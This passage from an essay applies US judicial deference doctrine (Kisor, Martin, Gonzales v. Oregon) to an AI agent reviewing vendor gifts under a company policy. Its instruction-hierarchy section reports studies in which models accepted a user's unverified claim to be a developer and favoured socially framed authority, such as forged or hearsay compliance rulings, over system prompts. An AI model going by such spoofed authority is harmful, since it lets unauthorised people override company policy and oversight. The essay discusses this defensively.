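The policy defines value as retail price, which cannot reasonably be read as wholesale cost. The bottle is therefore above the gift limit, and the team's ruling falls outside the range of reasonable readings. The team may have a decent argument that wholesale cost better measures a vendor's generosity, but that is an argument for amending the policy. As with the $900 gift from a strategic vendor, the agent should hold the approval and refer the conflict to the policy owner instead of adopting the ruling.

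"Retail price" can be clear for one bottle and ambiguous for another. If a bottle lists at $110 but a discount chain sells it for $95, the definition doesn't settle which price counts. The compliance team could rule that the agent should use the list price, or the lowest price available to an ordinary shopper, and either ruling would fall within the range of reasonable readings.

The policy is still ambiguous about the free $600 conference pass for the buyer who gives a talk. Suppose that the agent finds no clause on conferences in any company policy, that earlier versions define a gift in the same words, and that the approval memo mentions only vendors' influence on purchasing. The policy's purpose favors the compliance team, but the words "fair value in return" favor the buyer at least as much. The buyer can reasonably argue that the talk is fair value, and the team can reasonably argue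 that company time doesn't count, so the team's ruling that the pass is a gift is within the range of reasonable readings.

The team's reasons matter as much as its result. Suppose it had instead ruled that the pass is a gift because anything a vendor provides is a gift, whatever the employee gives for it. This reading removes "for which the employee gives no fair value in return" from the definition, so even an employee who paid the full $600 would have received a gift. The agent should reject that reading even though it agrees that the pass might be a gift.

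### Asking the question twenty times

An agent can roughly estimate how open a question is by answering it many times and counting the answers. This is a proposal, not an established method, but Miller suggested something similar for judges in *Extraordinary Meaning*. A judge would have a model generate many answers to a question about ordinary meaning, then sort them into patterns to look for angles the judge had missed.

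Suppose a vendor sends a buyer two $60 gift baskets in one month, and the agent has to decide whether the $100 limit applies to each gift or to the total. The agent writes the question in twenty ways. Some versions ask whether the buyer may keep the second basket, and others ask whether the buyer must return it. Some reverse the order of the options or restate the facts. In the first round, the agent answers using only the clause that sets the limit, and 11 answers apply it to each gift while 9 apply it to the total.

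In the second round the agent also has the definitions, the rest of the policy, the earlier versions and the approval papers. An old version capped gifts at $100 "per vendor per year", and according to a memo, the board dropped those words because nobody could keep track of the totals. The agent now applies the limit to each gift in 19 answers and to the total in 1. These figures are invented, but a shift like this would suggest that the policy only looked ambiguous. If the second round had ended 12 to 8, as it might for the conference pass, the agent would have some reason to think the documents don't settle the question.

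*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Luxi He and colleagues, has a formula for this kind of disagreement. They use the Shannon entropy of the answers,

$$D = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of interpreters who give answer $y$. With two possible answers and logarithms to base 2, $D$ is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers split evenly. The invented split of 11 to 9 gives about 0.99, and 19 to 1 gives about 0.29.

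The agent should choose the twenty wordings in advance and leave the compliance ruling and the buyer's arguments out of them. Otherwise, whoever writes the most persuasive disclosure will influence the count. The agent should also record which passage each answer relies on, because legal ambiguity depends on whether a reading is reasonable, and a single dissenting answer may cite an exception on page 14 that the other nineteen missed.

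### What else the split measures

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when a policy is clear. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 difficult legal questions to several models, 20 times each, and called a model unstable on a question if its answers didn't all favor the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Hard questions might explain some of the instability, but both models had the same questions, so the nearly fivefold difference must come from the models.

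Small changes of wording can matter even more. Legal interest in the subject grew after Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models learn from a wide range of ordinary writing. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) warned in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* that lawyers could easily rely on such answers inappropriately, and recommended using the models only alongside other tools.

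*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) then tested the idea on a larger scale. It used 138 scenarios about insurance coverage that an earlier study had shown to more than 1,300 Americans, and gave each one to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings reversed the order of "yes or no", others added a "not", and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. Models gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. One large Llama model's rate of finding coverage moved by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree or disagree with was made negative.

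These results exaggerate the problem for a modern agent. Most of the models had little training beyond the basic stages, because the researchers were testing the claim that reading a lot of text is enough. They also judged each model by the first word of its answer, which left it no room to reason. One wording asked models to disagree with a negative statement, which confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Even so, an agent as inconsistent as GPT-4 could easily produce a 7-to-2 split about a clear policy.

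The opposite error is harder to notice, because the answers agree. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios under the basic wording, so their answers did not depend on the contracts. GPT-4 matched the majority of people at best 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracks and leaks, and her insurance covers damage from a sudden "flow of water". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of the people did. Asking GPT-4 that question twenty times might well have produced a unanimous answer that most readers of the policy would reject.

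*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a related pattern when it compared models' and people's judgments of what is reasonable. The models tracked human judgments fairly well on average, but their answers varied far less than people's did. Employees can therefore disagree widely even when model answers differ only slightly.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) provide more encouraging evidence in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They measure a policy's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about its application to a set of cases, which fits the legal idea that ambiguity depends on the case. Their preliminary analysis in two policy areas found that disagreement among simulated raters correlated with disagreement among real people. Both findings could be true, since models could disagree more about the clauses that divide people more and still disagree far less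 than people do. An agent could then use splits among simulated raters to rank a company's clauses by ambiguity, but a 19-to-1 split would not mean that 95% of employees agree.

### How instructions change the answer

Whether readings split also depends on how the agent has been told to interpret the policy. He and colleagues had five open models judge whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For the rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in over 85% of them.

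They then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested twelve interpretive instructions, such as reading narrowly, reading broadly, or applying a particular legal canon, giving all the models the same instruction each time. Over 5,000 real conversations, the models' disagreement on each rule was highest or nearly highest when they had no instruction. Not every instruction reduced disagreement on every rule. Without an instruction, the models also leaned toward broad readings, though the lean varied by rule.

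Telling an agent how to read policies should make its answers more consistent, and a company that wants its board's words to have effect should probably do it. But an instruction can also hide real ambiguity. An agent told to read "gift" broadly might call the conference pass a gift twenty times out of twenty, even though the documents are as ambiguous as before. The agent could repeat the second round under a narrow instruction and a broad one. If the answer changes and both readings fit the documents, the policy is probably ambiguous.

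Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement much further. One rule said that responses "must discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty. When this was changed to "must not promote or condone" such acts, average entropy across twelve simulated interpreters fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial shift in meaning. But a response that ignores the subject satisfies the new rule and arguably not the old one. The researchers also acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule-maker wanted. An agent that finds an unclear clause can propose clearer wording to the policy owner, but it shouldn't apply its own rewrite.

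### Spotting ambiguity directly

An agent could also look for ambiguities directly instead of counting. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet searched business tasks for three planted ambiguities each. Their F1 scores were above 0.93 for imprecise definitions and inconsistent information, but results on the other types varied widely. F1 combines the share of planted problems a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The instructions also required the models to report exactly three types, which stopped them from hedging but meant that no model had to conclude that a text was clear. An agent reading a policy often has to reach that conclusion, and one that couldn't would let the wine ruling through.

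*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a model to label ambiguities in Greek statutes. Its labels for vague terms and delegations to the executive overlapped by more than 70% with those of a simple pattern-matching program. A list of vague terms is useful for someone drafting a policy, but it doesn't show whether any of the terms affects a particular disclosure.

A company can estimate how much of a split comes from the agent rather than the policy by including questions with known answers. If the agent splits 17 to 3 on whether the $150 bottle exceeds the limit, then a 17-to-3 split on another question is no evidence that the policy is unclear. Running the questions on a second model would expose some of the errors that one model makes consistently, and occasionally asking a dozen employees would show whether the people who have to follow the policy disagree in ways that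 neither model's answers reflect.

Sometimes an agent still won't be able to tell whether a policy is ambiguous. It should then ask the policy owner before adopting the ruling, because an unnecessary question does less harm than adopting an unsound ruling.

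## An official position

The compliance team's ruling on the conference pass falls within the range of reasonable readings, so the agent next has to find out whose reading it is. Under *Kisor*, a judge can defer only to the agency's "authoritative" or "official position", not to any statement by someone who works there. The Supreme Court based this limit on the reason judges defer at all, which is that Congress gives the power to make rules, and the powers that usually go with it, to the agency alone. An official who speaks only for himself doesn't hold that power, so a judge has no reason to defer to his reading.

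The head of an agency can't personally approve everything, which the justices called "a reality of bureaucratic life". They therefore required, at a minimum, that a reading come from "those actors, using those vehicles, understood to make authoritative policy in the relevant context". A vehicle is the form a reading takes, such as a published notice, a letter or a speech. An offhand remark by an official with authority doesn't qualify because it isn't a proper vehicle, and neither does a polished publication whose author had no authority. In either case the judge may not defer to the reading, however sensible, although it can still have persuasive weight.

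### Staff opinions, a speech and a phone call

Staff can speak for an agency. In the Supreme Court's *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Milhollin* (1980), people who had bought cars on credit sued the finance company. Their contracts let the company demand the whole remaining debt after a missed payment, but the page that disclosed the credit terms didn't mention this. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the disclosure regulations, had concluded that lenders had to disclose this right separately only if they refunded unearned interest differently than when a buyer chose to pay early. The justices unanimously accepted that view, finding it "unrealistic" to draw a radical distinction between the Board and its staff when deference rests on expertise.

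They also had a more formal reason. In 1976 Congress had protected lenders who followed a reading by an employee "duly authorized" by the Board to issue it. The Board published these official interpretations in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, and people could ask for a chance to comment on them. Unofficial staff opinions gave lenders no such protection.

Expertise and authority can be reasons to defer to different people in a company. If expertise is the reason, the analyst who has handled three hundred speaker passes may deserve more deference than the chief compliance officer who signs the rulings. If authority is the reason, only the officer's reading counts. At this step *Kisor* requires authority and leaves expertise to a separate condition. As a law professor, Kagan had argued with David Barron for a stricter rule on statutes, under which courts would defer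 to an agency's reading only when the person Congress gave the power to, generally the agency head, took personal responsibility for the decision. *Kisor* is looser because it allows deference to staff readings. But the personal responsibility test suits a company well, and an agent can check for a signature.

*Kisor* also cites three cases in which lower courts refused to treat a statement as an agency's official position, two of them from the D.C. Circuit. In *Paralyzed Veterans of America v. D.C. Arena L.P.* (1997), the dispute over whether wheelchair users must be able to see over standing crowds, the court would not treat a mid-level official's speech as his department's position. In *N.Y. State Department of Social Services v. Bowen* (1987), it would not give that status to an informal memorandum about a telephone conversation between employees.

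The third refusal, in the Seventh Circuit's *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15* (2012), is the most useful for companies. Workers at nuclear power plants need clearance to move around without an escort, and a plant's owner can revoke it. Since 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had allowed labor arbitrators to review revocations. After it amended its regulations in 2009, an industry group wrote in published guidance that the owner's internal review was final. The Commission's staff then described the industry's document in a guide as an acceptable way to comply. Exelon, which owned several plants, argued that the Commission had thereby adopted the industry's reading.

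The judges gave three reasons for not deferring, each sufficient by itself. First, the staff's guide did not cover arbitrators, so there was no answer to defer to. Second, the Commission had disclaimed such guides. This one carried a notice that guides are not substitutes for regulations and that nobody has to comply with them, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) had also printed on an earlier guide. Under one of the Commission's regulations, the only employee interpretation that bound it was a written one by its General Counsel, unless the Commission specifically authorized otherwise in writing. Third, the staff could not overturn a reading that the Commission had published in 1991. The Seventh Circuit added that an agency's staff certainly may not hand the job of interpretation to the companies it regulates.

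### One judge out of a hundred

The reading in Kisor came from a single member of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and the Supreme Court left open whether such a decision could count as the whole department's position. It compared the Board's output with the rulings in an earlier case about deference to agencies' readings of statutes. In that case, it had refused to defer to rulings that 46 scattered offices were "churning out" at a rate of 10,000 a year. The Federal Circuit never had to decide whether the Board member's reading was official, because it later found the regulation clear.

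A compliance analyst who answers tickets is in much the same position as the Board member. Suppose that four analysts each close thirty tickets a day, or about 30,000 a year in total. Nobody reviews their answers or expects them to check what a colleague told someone else. Two of them may well have given opposite answers about speakers' passes. Each answer still settles its own ticket, as the Board member's decision settled Kisor's claim until he appealed. The agent should follow the answer for that buyer but not treat it as the compliance team's reading of the policy.

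The answers lack official status because no step turns one person's answer into the team's, not because of the number of tickets. If the chief compliance officer reviewed the answers each month and published the ones she endorsed, those would have it, even though an analyst had drafted every word.

### Six checks

An agent can turn the requirement into six questions about a ruling. The questions are based on the cases, but no court has adopted them as a list.

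1. Who issued it? The agent needs a named person or body. "Compliance" is too vague to match against a delegation.
2. Under what delegation? A charter, a clause in the policy or a settled practice has to give the issuer power to interpret this particular policy. The delegation may have limits, such as a second signature for rulings on expensive gifts. A ruling also can't reverse a reading that the policy owner or the board has already given, just as the Commission's staff could not reverse the Commission.
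3. Through which channel? The ruling should appear where the company puts its official readings.
4. Is it general or for one case? "Free passes for speakers are gifts" covers the next buyer. "Please decline the pass for the March conference" doesn't.
5. Is it current? Someone may have replaced or withdrawn the ruling, or the board may have rewritten the clause it interprets.
6. Has anyone disclaimed it? A footer such as "general guidance only, see the policy for the rules" does for a company's FAQ what the Commission's notice did for its guides.

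If the issuer had no power to interpret the policy, used the wrong channel or disclaimed the ruling, the ruling isn't official and has only persuasive weight. A ruling for one case can be official for that case and no other. If the board has amended the policy since the ruling, the agent should check whether the words the ruling interprets are still there.

These questions are easier to answer than whether a policy is ambiguous, because the answers are mostly on record. Two copies of an agent that look up the same entry should find the same signature, but they might disagree about whether a talk is "fair value".

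Because the test uses the word "understood," a position can be official without formal paperwork, though the justices didn't specify whose understanding counts. In a company, it should sensibly be that of the policy owner and the employees whom the policy binds. A firm of thirty people may have no register, but if everyone knows that the head of compliance posts her decisions in one chat channel and that those posts are final, the posts are official. Chat replies are not official if only the compliance team considers them binding.

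Some companies put the same disclaimer in the footer of every document, including rulings they expect everyone to follow. An agent should still take the disclaimer literally, because the compliance team can remove it from a ruling in a minute to make clear that the ruling is meant to bind.

### Three versions of the ruling on the pass

Suppose the agent finds the ruling in a register that the compliance team publishes to all employees. The entry reads: "A free pass to a vendor's event is a gift even if the employee speaks there, because the company pays for the employee's time." The chief compliance officer signed it in May, the compliance charter gives her power to interpret the gifts policy, and the register lists the entry as in force. The entry passes all six checks, so the agent can move on to the remaining conditions. If the charter authorized her team only to monitor and train, the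 entry would fail the delegation check, even though it was signed and published.

Now suppose the ruling exists only as a chat message from an analyst to the agent: "Speaker passes count as gifts, so this one's a no." Employees must log in to the chat system, so the agent has good evidence that the analyst wrote it. But the charter doesn't mention analysts, and the message answers a question about one buyer. The agent should refuse this pass and weigh the analyst's reasons, if she gave any. When another buyer discloses a speaker's pass, the agent should read the policy again or ask the compliance team for a general ruling, rather than cite the message as the company's position.

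In the last version, a sales manager emails the agent: "I checked with compliance and they said speaker passes are gifts." This is much like the memorandum about a telephone call. The manager may be honest and still have misheard, left out a condition, or asked about a pass for someone who wasn't speaking. The agent should treat the email as a lead, search the register, and ask the compliance team if it finds nothing. Holding the buyer's request for a day while it asks does little harm. If the email had said that compliance allows speakers' passes, the agent should not approve anything based on it. The manager's own staff may want to speak at vendors' events too, and people restricted by a policy shouldn't get to interpret it by reporting what compliance supposedly thinks.

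The chat message and the email fail for different reasons. A message is authentic if the compliance team said what the message attributes to it, and it has authority if the person who said it may settle what the policy means. The analyst's message is authentic but lacks authority, so stronger proof of who sent it wouldn't help. The email doesn't establish that the compliance team said what it reports. A copy of the chief compliance officer's signed ruling would establish both authenticity and authority, and the manager's role would no longer matter.

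Security tools mostly establish that a message is authentic. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a protocol for messages between AI agents, points out that logins and digital signatures prove who sent a message, but it is the sender whose claims are in doubt. It adds that a false claim accepted once becomes a premise for every later agent. With the pass, for example, one agent could accept the sales manager's email and write "compliance has ruled that speakers' passes are gifts" in the case notes, and the agent that handles the next disclosure would find that sentence in the company's own records. Agents should therefore give the next agent the number of the register entry, which it can look up, instead of a summary of what compliance decided.

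### How well models rank their sources

A language model receives the register entry, the chat message and the email as text, and it has to give each the right weight. Research on instruction hierarchy studies a related ability, deciding which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes the usual ranking, which puts the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. Under this ranking, a ruling that the agent retrieves with a search tool has the lowest priority, the same as any email the search returns.

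Models don't follow even the simple ranking consistently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and for others it made no difference which channel an instruction came through. In the Gemma-4 family, the system prompt had more influence on larger models. The small Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. In a closer study of four conflicts, it complied with the system prompt about 13% of the time, and the researchers raised this to 53% by altering its internal activity. All the conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, which a program can score, so the results don't show how a model would handle a dispute over who may interpret a gifts policy.

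*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and reports that models perform much worse when instructions conflict and that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helps little. Another benchmark it reviews found that models respond more to socially framed signs of authority than to the intended hierarchy. An email signed "Regional Vice President" might then influence an agent more than a plain register entry. So telling an agent in the system prompt who may interpret the company's policies won't ensure that it acts on this every time.

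A second model isn't a dependable check either. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' responses. Most judges did significantly worse than random guessing on examples drawn mostly from conflicts between system and user prompts. They tended to prefer the response that followed the user and violated the system prompt. An auditing model with the same tendency would approve the mistakes a company wanted it to catch.

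False claims of identity are a separate problem. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) had a user falsely claim, without proof, to be one of a model's developers. All five models rejected the claim at first, but Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 accepted it later in the conversation, although the user had still produced no credential. ChatGPT and Claude continued to answer that they could not verify it. The test was small, so it shows that a model can come to accept such a claim after rejecting it, but not how often this happens.

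Qwen and Mistral accepted the false identity, but when the researchers asked whether the user now had more access, both answered no. Abbas and Xu conclude that identity and authorization are distinct and that applications should keep them separate. That separation protects a company's files better than it protects its policies. An agent that mistakes a user for the chief compliance officer needs no extra permission to adopt the officer's supposed reading of "fair value", and no access control would stop it from applying that reading to the next buyer.

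Most of these tests also differ from an agent's working conditions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that one of the best-known benchmarks gave models ready-made tool results instead of letting them run the tools. Newer and larger models may do considerably better than Llama-3.1-8B. Even so, a company has little reason to leave these checks to a model's judgment when ordinary software can do most of them. The agent can submit an entry number to a program that looks up the register and returns the issuer, delegation, scope and status. If a chat message claims that the chief compliance officer withdrew the entry yesterday, the program will still return "in force" until someone with permission changes the register. The model then has to judge only whether the entry covers the buyer's case.

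Under this arrangement, an employee who can edit the register can forge a ruling without the agent noticing, so the company should restrict who can make changes and keep a log of them. If the register lags behind real decisions, the agent will briefly give a sound ruling too little weight. That does limited harm, because the agent can still follow the ruling in the case at hand.

### What the company has to publish

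The test depends on a written statement of who may interpret which policy. The Commission's regulation about its General Counsel is a good model because it grants the power and denies it to everyone else. A company's version could read: "Only a written interpretation that the chief compliance officer signs and publishes in the register settles what this policy means. The policy owner may overrule it." The board or the policy owner has to adopt that text, since a compliance team can't grant itself the power. The statement should also specify the status of FAQs, training slides, answers to tickets and the answers of any chatbot the compliance team runs. If it leaves out the chatbot, an agent may adopt another model's guess as the company's position.

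Each register entry needs the clause it interprets, the version of the policy, the issuer, the date, the cases it covers and its status. It should also answer the question in dispute. In *Exelon*, the Seventh Circuit relied on an earlier case in which the Supreme Court refused to defer to an official staff commentary because the commentary largely repeated the regulation's ambiguity. An entry stating that "passes are gifts unless the employee gives fair value" would have the same flaw, since the buyer and the compliance team already agree on that much.

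Employees also need to be able to read the register, because they have to follow the policy and because a reading that only the agent can see isn't one the company generally understands as its own. Congress protected lenders who relied on official interpretations, which suggests that the company could also promise not to discipline an employee who followed a published ruling that later turned out to be wrong.

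Publishing rulings takes work, and a busy compliance team may prefer to keep answering tickets. Kagan argued, in a part of her opinion that only three other justices joined, that limits on deference give agencies "a strong incentive" to circulate their interpretations early and widely. A company can create the same incentive by having its agents adopt only published rulings. The compliance team would then have a reason to publish one entry about speakers' passes instead of answering the same question every time a buyer is invited to speak.

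## Substantive expertise

The signed register entry on speakers' passes is the compliance team's official position, so the agent next has to consider the entry's subject. Under *Kisor*, an agency's reading must "in some way implicate its substantive expertise". The Supreme Court reasoned that Congress presumably wouldn't have let an agency settle an ambiguity if the agency knew no more about the question than a judge.

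The relevant knowledge comes from an agency's ordinary duties. Justice Kagan's most technical example is a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation that gives a company exclusive rights to a drug if the FDA has never approved its "active moiety", roughly the part of the molecule that has the medical effect. Kagan wrote that a judge probably has no idea whether a company creates a new moiety when it joins an approved one to lysine, an amino acid, through a non-ester covalent bond. The FDA regularly deals with such questions.

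An agency has a weaker claim to deference on a matter within another agency's authority. The justices also said that judges may be better suited to interpret a simple common-law property term or decide a question about the award of attorney's fees. Courts handle both regularly, whereas an energy regulator might encounter a property term only occasionally.

### What would settle the question?

An agent can apply this condition by asking what knowledge would settle the ambiguity and whether the compliance team has that knowledge through its work. The answer depends on the exact question, and one conference pass can raise several questions.

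Suppose the choice between readings of "fair value in return" depends on whether vendors use speaking slots to influence purchasing. The compliance team has direct experience with this question because it reads disclosures from every department, sees which vendors offer passes and when, and investigates complaints.

Suppose that another company policy requires employees to report taxable benefits to payroll, and the compliance team rules that a speaker's pass isn't taxable. The team may be right, but it doesn't gain expertise in tax law from its work. The company's tax department handles such questions, and the tax authority and the courts make the final decision. The agent should give the ruling persuasive weight at most and ask the tax department.

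Suppose the supplier contract entitles the company to "two complimentary registrations" at the vendor's conference each year. If the buyer's pass is one of them, the company has already bargained for it, and it is hard to call it a gift to the buyer. The lawyers who drafted the contract and the purchasing staff who negotiated it know more than the compliance team does about whether "registrations" includes speakers' passes. The vendor is also a party to the contract, so no department of the company can settle its meaning alone.

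A single ruling can mix questions inside and outside compliance's expertise. The register entry treats the pass as a gift "because the company pays for the employee's time". Whether an employee can give value with time the company has paid for is a conflict-of-interest question, which compliance handles. But whether a buyer who speaks on a Saturday is working depends on her employment terms, which human resources knows better. The agent can defer to compliance on the first question and still ask human resources about the second.

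### Two bodies and one set of rules

Sometimes two bodies each have a plausible claim to interpret the same rule. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Supreme Court had to choose between the Secretary of Labor, whom Congress had told to write and enforce workplace safety standards, and an independent three-member Commission, which Congress had set up to hear employers' challenges.

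The Secretary's inspector found that CF&I Steel had given 28 employees respirators that failed a fit test, which exposed some of them to coke-oven emissions above the legal limit. He cited the company under a regulation requiring a "respiratory protection program" and proposed a $10,000 penalty. The Commission threw out the citation because it read that regulation as requiring only training in respirator use, and a separate one as covering fit. The federal appeals court found the regulations ambiguous and deferred to the Commission, reasoning that a body that decides cases must have the power to declare the law.

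The justices unanimously reversed. The Secretary had written the standards and so was better placed than the Commission to reconstruct their purpose. As the enforcer, the Secretary also saw far more of the problems that arose under them, because the Commission saw only the small share of citations that employers contested. The Secretary was therefore more likely to learn what effect a given reading would have. Congress had also wanted a single official to answer for the whole program.

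CF&I argued that Congress had created the Commission to protect employers from an enforcer's biased readings. The justices took the concern seriously but thought review for reasonableness, first by the Commission and then by the courts, gave enough protection. They limited their decision to this statute and sent the case back for a ruling on whether the Secretary's reading was reasonable.

A company might have a compliance team that applies the gifts policy and an ethics panel that hears employees' appeals. If they publish conflicting but reasonable readings, and the company hasn't specified whose reading prevails, *Martin* gives the agent a reason to prefer the team's. The reason is stronger if the team also wrote the policy. The team also has broader experience with the policy, because the panel sees only the cases that employees appeal.

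The same reasoning fits less well once an AI agent handles the routine disclosures. The agent then sees nearly all the cases, and the compliance team starts to resemble the Commission because it sees only those that the agent refers or that employees dispute.

Handling the routine cases doesn't make the agent a better interpreter than the compliance team. The forms it reviews show what a vendor offered, but not whether the buyer later favored that vendor, and each form may go to a separate copy of the agent with no record of the others. But the team's expertise could decline as its share of the cases shrinks, and the loss would be hard to notice because the team would still have its old mandate. A company can slow this by regularly sending the team a sample of the agent's routine approvals, along with the purchasing decisions that followed.

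### Words that someone else wrote

An agency can also lack expertise because it didn't choose the words it is interpreting. In 1994 Oregon's voters approved a law that lets doctors prescribe a lethal dose of drugs to terminally ill patients who request it. Federal law controls those drugs, and a 1971 regulation issued by the Attorney General requires every prescription to serve "a legitimate medical purpose". In November 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that assisting suicide is not such a purpose, which put Oregon doctors' registrations at risk.

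In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the government asked for Auer deference because Attorney General Ashcroft was interpreting his own department's regulation. The majority refused because the regulation did little more than repeat the statute. It copied two of the statute's phrases, summarized others, and did not specify who decides whether a medical purpose is legitimate. The dispute was therefore about what Congress meant. An agency gains no special authority to interpret its own words when it merely paraphrases a statute instead of using its expertise to write a rule.

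The government also argued that Ashcroft's decision was legal, not medical. The majority found that he and his lawyers had relied heavily on medical judgments, which Congress had left to the Secretary of Health and Human Services to the extent that federal officials made them at all. Ashcroft had apparently consulted nobody outside his department, although one of his advisers had told Oregon that any review would include its views. Because he lacked medical expertise and had not consulted those who had it, even the persuasive weight of his reading was reduced. An agent can likewise check what a ruling's reasons depend on, regardless of how the ruling is labeled.

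Dissenting in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), Scalia doubted that there was any exception for copied words, since the majority cited no authority for it and *Auer* had given broadly drawn regulations as much respect as narrow ones. *Kisor* has since confirmed the exception and linked it to expertise. But *The Anti-Parroting Canon*, a law journal article on the rule, points out that the same words can sometimes mean different things depending on who is speaking.

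Suppose a company's gifts policy, in a clause copied from an anti-bribery statute, forbids employees to give "anything of value" to a "public official" to win business. The compliance team rules that managers at a state-owned hospital aren't public officials, so a salesman may buy one an expensive dinner. The ambiguity comes from the statute, and the team knows no more than any other reader about the lawmakers' choice of words. If the ruling is wrong, the salesman may also break the law by buying the dinner, even if the company has recorded it as allowed. The agent should hold the approval and ask the legal department.

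American courts no longer treat a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as binding. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* requires judges to exercise independent judgment on questions of law (McGinnis and Pillari 2026). An agency's view can still inform a court to the extent that it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End*. An AI agent can make the same distinction between facts and interpretation. If the compliance team knows who appoints the hospital's managers and who pays them, the agent should give that information more weight than the team's definition of "public official".

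A stricter ruling needs different treatment. Suppose the team rules that the clause also covers managers at private hospitals that receive state money. A company may forbid more than the law does, and its board may have used the statute's words to set a broader rule as a safety margin. If the approval memo shows that the board intended this, it does matter that the words are the board's and not the legislature's. How wide the margin should be then depends partly on the risks of the company's business, which compliance knows. Without such evidence, the agent should assume that the board copied the statute to forbid what the statute forbids. Either way, the agent can refuse the dinner while it asks.

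### A matter of degree

The phrase "in some way implicate" sets a low bar. The justices added that "more prosaic-seeming questions also commonly implicate policy expertise", and gave the pâté jar and the cost of accommodating disabled people as examples. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a 2023 case in which the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation (FCIC) had denied a farm's $2 million claim because of how it read the words "farming activity". The judge applied the *Kisor* conditions, including expertise, and deferred to the FCIC.

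If "farming activity" calls for expertise, then "fair value" surely can. By this stage the agent has already found that the policy's wording leaves two readings open. The remaining choice is about which arrangements with vendors the company should tolerate, and knowing English doesn't help much with that. An agent could easily overlook this and reason that the compliance team has no special knowledge, because "fair value" is plain English and the agent understands English at least as well as the team does.

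Almost any question about gifts from vendors will touch the compliance team's work. The condition is most useful for questions at the edge of the team's expertise, and an agent should find that a ruling fails it only when the deciding question clearly falls within someone else's. A stricter approach would let the agent dismiss nearly any ruling by describing its subject narrowly enough.

An agent that decides the compliance team has no expertise in tax also has to avoid treating itself as the expert. A judge who decides that an agency knows nothing special about attorney's fees does know about them herself, but the agent's decision doesn't give it expertise in tax. A language model can write fluently about the taxation of fringe benefits without knowing which country taxes the buyer or what her contract provides. Its confidence isn't a good guide either, as GPT-4's answer about the sculptor's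 bathtub showed.

The agent should compare the compliance team's expertise with that of the company's other departments, not with its own. This will sometimes waste the agent's knowledge. If it notices that a ruling relies on a repealed tax rule, it should tell the compliance and tax departments, but it shouldn't treat its own recollection of the law as the company's answer.

### What an agent can see of expertise

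An agent can check the team's mandate, which a charter or a policy clause usually records. A mandate to handle conflicts of interest covers the conference pass but not payroll tax. The agent can also search the register and old tickets to see whether the team regularly deals with that kind of case.

The reasons in a ruling are further evidence of whether the team used its expertise. If the team had written, to use invented figures, that 29 of the 41 speakers' passes disclosed since 2023 arrived within three months of a contract renewal, that would show it drawing on what it had learned from its work, and an agent with access to the records could check the count. A phrase such as "in our experience" is much weaker evidence, because anyone could write it, including a language model that helped draft the ruling.

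The agent can't see whether the analysts learned anything from their tickets, or whether an analyst who did has since left. It may also lack access to a confidential investigation that explains why the team distrusts a particular vendor, and the team may be right to leave that investigation out of a register every employee can read. A short ruling can therefore rest on a great deal of knowledge.

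These gaps are less of a problem under *Kisor* because the condition concerns an agency's ordinary duties, so a judge doesn't have to examine what a particular official knew. An AI agent can likewise presume that the compliance team has expertise on subjects within its mandate if the records show that it regularly works on them. The presumption is weaker for a new team, or for a subject that the board recently added to the charter.

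A company can settle many doubtful cases in advance by listing which department answers which kind of question. When a ruling depends on another department's subject, the compliance team can consult that department and name the person who answered. If a register entry on passes included a tax adviser's signed answer to the tax question, the agent would have good reason to rely on that part of the ruling too.

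## Fair and considered judgment

*Kisor* requires an agency's reading to reflect its "fair and considered judgment", because a ruling can come from the right officer, through the right channel, on a subject she knows well, and still exist only to get someone out of trouble. The Supreme Court defined that phrase mainly by what it excludes. A judge should not defer to a "convenient litigating position", meaning a reading that an agency adopts because it would help win a lawsuit, or to a justification that the agency invents to defend something it has already done.

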